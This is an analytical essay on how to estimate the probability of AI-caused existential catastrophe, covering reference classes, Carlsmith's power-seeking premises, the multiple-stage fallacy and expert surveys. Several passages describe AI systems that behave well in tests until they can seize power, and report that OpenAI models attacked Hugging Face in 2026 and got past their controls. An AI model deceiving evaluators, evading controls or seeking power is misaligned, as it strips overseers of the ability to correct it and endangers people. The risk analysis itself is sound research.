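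### Is the base rate zero?

Human survival over hundreds of thousands of years is reasonable evidence that the extinction risk from asteroids is low. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about 80 years. For superintelligence, it doesn't favour a low estimate over a high one, because no transition to superintelligence has happened yet. Some critics of high estimates of extinction risk still argue that the base rate is zero, since humans have never gone extinct, and that any estimate should start close to zero. Anyone who wants to start there has to use another reference class, such as past inventions, and defend the comparison.

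A popular reply is that if extinction would have left nobody to count, everyone who counts will find zero extinctions, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy all observers occur. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, quotes an extreme version from the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argue that if intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long can't rule out that something sterilises the average cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. Thomas rejects the claim that this selection effect biases the historical record.

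Any such bias is probably small for natural risks. If disasters usually wiped out species like ours within 1,000 years, and science usually took a million years to develop, the rare species that developed science would have done so unusually fast. Its scientists would typically find that their species was only about 1,000 years old, whereas humans have existed for 200,000 years. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the development of science as a single chance step, correcting for the bias raised their limits by less than a factor of two.

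The correction becomes large only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop. They think this is implausible, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their limits also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose extinction wouldn't have stopped humans from doing science.

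The reply is weaker still for inventions, because people could make forecasts before the inventions existed. Someone who in 1950 gave humanity a 90% chance of reaching 2000 made a better forecast than someone who gave it 10%. A forecaster worried about the bias can instead study disasters short of extinction, since these leave witnesses.

A more ordinary selection effect comes from people choosing examples after they know how things turned out. In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun cited past fears about writing, the printing press and trains, all of which proved wrong, as reasons to doubt the fears about AI. A fair count would also include alarms about airships and certain pesticides, where the danger was real. These wouldn't add any extinctions to the record, but they would weaken the claim that people always exaggerate the dangers of a new technology.

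### Sound and convenient classes

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander's reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, shows how much the choice of reference class can change the estimate. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, which puts the base rate of extinction at about 0%. But Alexander also says that an intelligent species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and was wiped out by it each time, which puts the rate at about 100%. With Laplace's rule, these counts give 1/102, or 1%, and 13/14, or 93%.

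Alexander offers the second class only to show that the first proves little. The second is also much weaker than it looks, because a species can disappear from the fossil record by gradually evolving into the next one, and Freitas-Groff doesn't count such cases as one species causing another's extinction.

People call this exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander thinks base rates don't make the question any easier. Freitas-Groff finds them more useful. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows what a person has to rely on to reach a given number. Among his classes that deal with extinction itself, only the megafauna class gives a probability above 50%. Someone whose estimate is that high therefore needs to defend that comparison or have strong evidence from elsewhere, such as evidence about how AI systems work. Someone who says 0.001%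 has to explain why asteroids are a better guide than inventions.

Forecasters can best avoid choosing a class for the answer it gives by stating the class, and the rule for what belongs in it, before computing anything. A forecaster who counts 200 alarms, dislikes the resulting 0.5% and then merges them into 20 categories has multiplied the estimated risk by nine without learning anything about AI. It also helps to use several classes, including at least one that seems likely to give an unwelcome answer. To estimate arrival dates, for example, Davidson used four classes, some of which he expected to give high probabilities and some low, and published each result with a note on how much weight he gave it.

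The final adjustment also depends on the class. A reader might start from 5% for past inventions, or odds of 1 to 19, and judge that an invention that ends humanity is four times as likely to have its own goals as one that doesn't. The odds then become 4 to 19, or about 17%. Making the same adjustment to the figure for more capable species would count goals twice, because animals already have their own. If the classes still disagree widely after sensible adjustments, the forecaster should report the whole spread, such as "between 0.1% and 10%, mostly depending on whether AI is more like an invention or a new species".

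## Multiplying the steps that lead to disaster

Reference classes leave out most of what people know about AI itself. To use that knowledge, a forecaster can break a disaster into steps that all have to happen, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown in much the same way.

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He estimated how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

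### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy, but they need not be superintelligent. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help those plans succeed.

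| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
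| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%, but didn't publish new figures for the separate premises. Treating the first two premises as certain would raise the estimate from 5% to about 10%, with no change in his view of how dangerous the systems are.

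About a dozen people reviewed the report and gave their own numbers. They included Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Some of the answers were:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
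|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

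The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021. Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might fully automate AI research within months or a few years, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could already plan and hack well enough to get past their controls. A 25% or 30% chance of APS systems by 2070 therefore seems too low. Cal Newport's doubts about agents built on language models concern superintelligence, which would have to be more capable than an APS system.

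Carlsmith's remaining doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work, so few people would need AI that plans. Companies now build agents that run for days without supervision, which is hard to reconcile with that scenario.

One reason to believe premise 3 is that developers keep the systems that do well in tests, but don't directly control or understand their objectives. A system that behaves well only until it has a chance to gain power could pass the tests. Carlsmith still gave the premise only 40%. He expected developers to watch for deception and ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a reason for a higher estimate, although the first APS systems may be easier to align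 than superintelligence.

The premise also depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes it. The case does have a gap, because power can be useful for many goals without every agent that has those goals trying to disempower humanity to get it. But the thesis could be true even if these defences fail. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report, Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, and his overall estimate was 0.00002%, or one in five million. His criticism of the arguments supports a lower probability for the premise than Carlsmith's, but a figure near 0.1% would also need positive evidence that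 AI systems won't seek power.

The threshold in premise 4 is a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave the premise 65% because, if the earlier premises are true, people are already tempted to deploy dangerous systems, and he expected the least responsible to go first and put pressure on the rest. He left the other 35% mainly because the systems might lack the abilities or long-term goals needed to do so much damage, the people involved would have strong incentives to prevent such costly mistakes, and smaller accidents would probably happen first and give people a chance to respond. The Hugging Face attack was one such smaller accident. It makes unintended power-seeking more plausible, but it also gives companies and governments a reason to act, so its effect on premise 4 depends largely on what they do next.

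The reviewers disagree most about premise 5, which the superforecasters put at 5% and Kokotajlo at 95%. Carlsmith put it at 40%. He expected serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and pointed out that people have already held back from human cloning and, after several accidents, from nuclear power. He thought such corrections could fail if AI progress became very fast, if safe systems cost much more than risky ones, or if misaligned systems kept behaving well until they could win. Christiano now thinks a sustained acceleration in AI progress is more likely than not, which is a reason to raise the probability of this premise too.

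Nate Soares thinks there is hardly any gap in ability between an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage and one that can kill everybody. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that a small gain in ability can bring a large gain in power. For example, an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing working nanomachines doesn't have 90% of the power that the finished machines would give it. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took time to reach the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic. If AI develops like aeroplanes, people will see many failures that they can still correct.

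Few people would dispute premise 6 if losing power meant death, but Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the AIs' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Carlsmith doubted that greater intelligence would lead an AI to better goals. For example, an AI built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter. The superforecasters' 40% may largely reflect a different view of what counts as a catastrophe, so their record of accurate forecasts is weak evidence that the figure is right.

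### How far the answer can move

Because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 80% each would take Carlsmith's product from 5% to about 21%, while raising premise 6 from 95% to 100% would barely change it. Two people who want to know why their estimates differ should therefore start with the premises where their probabilities differ by the largest factor.

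Small differences in general confidence also change the product a lot. Someone who gives each of six steps 60% gets a product of 5%. At 80% each the product is 26%, and at 90% each it is 53%. In conversation, 80% and 90% both sound like "very probably", but over six steps 80% implies that disaster is unlikely, while 90% implies that it is more likely than not.

When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, his product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. His move from 5% to 10% is within that range, so outsiders shouldn't infer much from it.

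### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore at most about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

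Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to explain an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He holds that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, mainly because people don't raise their estimates for the later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump's support was solid, in which case he would pass each stage with a probability of 90%. Suppose there was an 80% chance that it was a fad, in which case he would pass each with a probability of 40%. Viewed from the start, his chance at any one stage is

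0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%

which agrees with Silver. But each success is evidence that the support is solid, so the chance of passing the next stage keeps rising. For the six stages it is 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. The product is 11%, about seven times what six steps of 50% would give. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets said.

The objection has three other parts. First, people shy away from very high probabilities, so every extra stage tends to lower the product even if it adds no real obstacle. Second, skeptics have an incentive to list more stages. Third, some of the listed stages may not be needed. For example, Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates.

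Carlsmith discussed this objection in his report. His chain could contain the same error as Silver's, since a hidden factor, such as how competent the people in charge are, affects several of the premises. Premise 5 assumes a world in which alignment was hard, people deployed dangerous systems anyway, and a trillion dollars of damage followed despite earlier warnings. People in that world are probably much worse at handling AI than we are. Carlsmith did raise his probability for premise 4 for this kind of reason, but then went back down to 40% for premise 5. That may be right, since taking over the world is far harder than doing a trillion dollars of damage, but the 40% has to be his estimate for that world rather than ours.

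Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that forecasters give up the method altogether, because the multiplication itself is correct. If all the steps are necessary and each probability really is conditional on the earlier steps, their product is the probability that they all happen. Silver's mistake was in the numbers he put in. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster who guesses the final answer directly may not notice how many separate things the disaster requires, and that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

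As a partial check, he also rewrote the argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately made the two versions agree, and he doubted that the exercise removed much bias. A better check would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

The probability of routes to disaster that the steps leave out can be added to the product. Carlsmith said that his product was a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, since somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like this. He also left out people using AI to do terrible things, and catastrophes in which AI does not seek power. Lifland, who gave the six premises 30%, put the risk of any existential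 catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

### What has to go right

Carlsmith's list makes disaster look unlikely, because humanity escapes if any one of the six premises is false. But in reply to Carlsmith's three-premise version, Soares gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of disaster, and said that even this was probably too low. Most of his remaining hope came from the chance that APS systems would arrive later than he expected.

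Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks humanity will survive only if it has a way to deploy AGI that prevents anyone from destroying the world, researchers solve alignment, and the organisation that builds the AGI can deploy it safely. If each of these had an even chance, humanity's chance of survival would be 12.5%.

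The multiple-stage objection applies here too, but this time it raises the estimated chance of survival, because a civilisation that manages one of these things is more likely to manage the others. If the three requirements behaved like the first three stages in the Trump model, the chance of meeting them all would be about 20%, even though each alone had an even chance. Someone who wants a high estimate of disaster can split survival into ten requirements as easily as a skeptic can split disaster into ten steps.

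The format of the argument shouldn't change the answer. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine, and still put the chance of avoiding the catastrophe at about 95%. Soares reaches a different answer because he thinks that dangerous AI is the default and that people will have little chance to correct mistakes.

The format can still affect what people consider. Lifland complained that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to think about whether one system will take over, whereas safety requires that nobody ever deploys such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance would be lower if the developers tended to succeed or fail together, as they probably would if they all used the same methods.

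### Adding up separate routes

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts all the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or nearly all humans into five groups, according to who, if anyone, intended the killing, and gives a story for each.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Solar panels and machines replace farms, and most people starve. |
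| States | Automated defences respond to each other's attacks until there is a world war. |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a deadly germ and tries to use its private vaccine to bargain. |
| Individuals | Terrorists practise in a simulated world until their plan to kill everyone works. |
| AI | AI systems take over with the help of human allies and later use the survivors as raw material. |

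Every such event fits at least one group. Some would fit two, so Critch and Tsimerman put each event in the first group in the table that it matches. The groups then don't overlap, and their probabilities can be added. Critch and Tsimerman give no numbers, but suppose someone puts 3% on the last group and 1% on each of the others, for a total of 7%. If she had considered only AI that means to kill, she would have missed more than half of that risk.

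Each story includes so many particular events that it almost certainly won't happen as told. A reader who finds the company with the private vaccine absurd has good reason to dismiss that story. But the probability that an institution causes the deaths includes every way it could do so, even ways no one has written down.

Adding this 7% to Carlsmith's 5% would double-count cases in which AI systems take over and kill people, because both estimates include them. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of human power that leaves everyone alive, whereas Critch and Tsimerman count only killing, and exclude even extinction through falling birth rates.

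Working backwards from a disaster can help to find routes that a chain of steps leaves out. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) assumes that the transition to AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity in the next decade or so, and considers which scenarios could have led there.

Long lists of routes to disaster tend to inflate the total. Many people are reluctant to assign less than 1% to anything they can picture, so a list of 30 routes will easily produce 30%. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs. A forecaster who adds routes should demand the same kind of evidence for each as she would for a single step in a chain.

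### Ranges and averages

To show how unsure they are about a premise, forecasters can enter a range of probabilities instead of a single number like Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3. A computer then picks a random value from each premise's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Carlsmith tried this with Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet for calculations with ranges. The results fell in a slightly narrower band than his 1–40%, because random picks are rarely all low or all high at once. He warned that the method misses some of the connections between premises.

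An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk took the idea further and got a much more optimistic result. The entrant asked 42 people interested in AI risk to put probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps without the 2070 deadline. Ignoring the spread in their answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The entrant then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the picks, repeating this 5,000 times. The central figure fell to 1.6%. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

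The drop happens because a low probability can shrink a product more than a high one can raise it. Six steps at 60% give about 5%. If one of them falls to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another step to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. Since no step can rise above 100%, four of the other five would have to reach it to make up for the one at 10%. The more the answers vary, the more often the computer picks a very low one.

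The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by multiplying the odds from all *n* results together and taking the *n*th root. Very low results lower this mean sharply. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was much higher, roughly in line with the contest sponsor's own estimate of 15%.

To see which average matters, suppose a passenger is about to board one of two ferries and can't tell which. One has a 0.1% chance of sinking and the other a 30% chance. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 2%, but her chance of sinking is

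0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 30% ≈ 15%

She needs that number to decide whether to board. A government likewise needs the ordinary average to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. The essay's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world can be true even if the chance of catastrophe is 15%, just as the passenger may well be on the safe ferry.

The spread matters for a different decision, which is how much to spend on learning whether the real risk is high or low. The entrant recommended that funders spend far more on this. The most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, which is close to Carlsmith's premise 5. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds.

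The random picks also combine one person's view of alignment with someone else's view of containment, as if the two were unrelated. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the steps are unrelated, the average product is 25%. If their probabilities are always both low or both high, it is 41%, even though the chances of 10% and 90% for each step haven't changed. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers suggest, so the random picks probably make even the ordinary average too low.

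It is also unclear what the 5,000 products represent. The essay treats disagreement among 42 people as uncertainty about a single true level of risk. But a very low answer may come from somebody who knows something important or from somebody who misread the question, and the calculation treats both the same way.

### Checking a decomposition

To check whether she has treated the premises as independent, a forecaster can ask what probability she would give each later premise if the earlier ones were false. If she would give premise 5 a probability of 40% whether developers had ignored years of accidents or responded well to each one, she hasn't taken the earlier premises into account, and the product of her probabilities is probably too low.

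She should also write down a number for everything outside the chain, even if only a rough guess, because leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

Finally, the forecaster should guess the overall probability directly, preferably before she multiplies, and compare it with the product. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave overall, though part of that gap may arise because the product of a group's medians needn't equal the median of its members' products. Such a gap doesn't show which number is wrong. Kokotajlo was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, which may be why he kept the higher figure, but a direct guess can also reflect little more than the forecaster's mood. Before choosing between the two numbers, she should be able to name the step she underrated, or the route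 she left out, that explains the difference.

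## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models

Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters, computer scientists, people who work on AI safety and, more recently, AI models about AI catastrophe. The typical answer is under 1% in one group and about 50% in another. The groups disagree, but they also answered different questions, and some consisted largely of people already worried about AI.

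### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Over four stages, participants made forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war.

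Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute tested bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts. Those who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This modestly supports the low estimates, because people with this skill also seem to be more accurate on short-range questions. It is unknown whether they are also more accurate over 75 years.

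The Forecasting Research Institute also wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, but its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money. Some of the reasons were practical. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled arguing with anonymous usernames in comment threads and waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

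The two groups also disagreed about how capable AI will become. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a separate survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Doubts about AI's capabilities therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because 1% is still below the experts' 3%, and the experts had not been told to assume AGI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two camps, whose estimates of existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%.

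The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The background material may also have influenced participants' forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, of which four were 5% and the highest was 10%. One participant suspected that people treated 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it.

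How people give their answer can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in odds. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test for such an effect, and even one a thousand times smaller would have changed the estimates by a factor of several hundred.

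### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely advances in AI are to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

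The 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very large numbers. Even without the most extreme 5% at each end, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk or that AI researchers see a 16% risk on average.

Other respondents got a version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, and their median was higher, at 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome and can't be more probable than all of them together. Presumably the second wording brought a specific scenario to mind, and people find specific scenarios easier to believe.

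The wording also affected the dates researchers gave. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Because the answers changed so much with the wording, respondents probably hadn't worked them out beforehand.

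A second weakness is that most people don't reply. In 2023 about 15% of those contacted did. A critic commenting on a post by AI Impacts argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Suppose a fifth of all researchers are worried and would answer 30%, while the rest would answer 2%. The true mean is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

If 20% of the worried researchers reply but only 10% of the others do, a third of the replies come from worried researchers and the mean is 11.3%. The median is 2% either way, which is one reason to prefer it here. AI Impacts tried to reduce this bias and found no sign that people were skipping particular questions because of their views. The survey could also be biased in the other direction, since people who think AI is very dangerous may choose not to become AI researchers.

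AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The 1,489 answers on the probability of human extinction or permanent severe disempowerment had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people contacted took part.

The doubling of the median in a year probably overstates how much researchers' fears grew, since the mean rose by less than two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median often jumps straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, had already answered at least 10%, so the median could have moved without many people changing their minds. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

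### Who turns up

Shortly before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, attendees answered a similar question about the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

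The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. This is unsurprising, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to build a career around it or travel to a summit about it. If nearly everyone at such a meeting would be worried whether or not the risk was high, their worry has a likelihood ratio close to 1. They may still be right, and their arguments can be good evidence. They have probably thought about the question for longer than most AI researchers.

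Some critics complained that the organisers had invited people who already agreed with one another and then given them memos by prominent members of the same circle. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another critic said that some groups were underrepresented, including researchers close to MIRI, who tend to give very high estimates, and academic computer scientists, who tend to give lower ones. Inviting more of both could have widened the spread further while leaving the median about the same.

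The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely, but not necessarily bad. This makes it hard to compare the summit's 25% with the 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, because the 3% was for extinction alone.

A large enough set of interviews can look like a survey. In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that Palisade acknowledges the sample isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts,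 most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

The clearest example of selection comes from a public talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

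The median answer beforehand was in the range 40–60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%, but the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. A question also used in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates shows the effect of this choice more directly. Before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, and only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates, but a gap this large is hard to explain without self-selection.

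Kestin and Soares also changed the question about probability, which they took from AI Impacts, by adding a sentence: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Someone who expects governments to step in could give 50% under that assumption and 10% without it. Respondents had to choose from seven ranges, five of which began at 20% or higher. Someone with no firm view might well pick a range near the middle one, 40–60%.

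After the event, the median moved up one 20-point range, to 60–80%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 didn't change. Those who had previously heard little about the subject moved most, and none of them moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

More people seem to have changed their minds in an hour at Harvard than in months of debate at the 2022 tournament, probably because the audiences differed. Most of the tournament's experts arrived with settled views, and at Harvard, three-quarters of those who had already heard a great deal about the subject also kept their original answer. The new estimates may not be more accurate than the old ones, since the newcomers had just heard the case from one of its best-known advocates, who also co-wrote the paper.

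### The expert panel

A standing panel avoids some of these problems because organisers choose its members and ask them new questions over time. The Forecasting Research Institute started one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025. Its members include computer scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking one more expert would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement.

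In the panel's ninth round, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked this under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers for 2100 were 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

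These conditional forecasts are more useful than a single number, because readers can supply their own view of how fast AI is moving. Someone who gives the rapid scenario 75% and the slow one 25% gets

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

The median expert's unconditional estimate was 5% by 2100. A person who gave the rapid scenario a three-in-eight chance would get the same figure, though this is only a rough guide, since medians don't combine exactly and many possibilities lie between the two scenarios. Of the two conditional figures, the 10% comes closer to measuring how dangerous superintelligence would be, but it still leaves out cases in which humanity loses control and most people live.

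Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill as much as a tenth of humanity, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed in a similar way about his fifth premise, the step from serious damage to permanent loss of power.

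The panel thinks smaller disasters are far more likely. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore seem to expect accidents and attacks involving AI, and their low estimates of extinction risk in 2022 seem to reflect doubt that these would escalate enough to kill billions.

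It isn't always clear which catastrophes to attribute to AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Experts who attributed more argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. For example, two experts could agree on the probability that automated weapons start a war during which terrorists release a germ that AI helped them design, but disagree on whether to count this as an AI catastrophe.

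In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched the rapid scenario. Its report at first wrongly presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The two differ because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will. The institute changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

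### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

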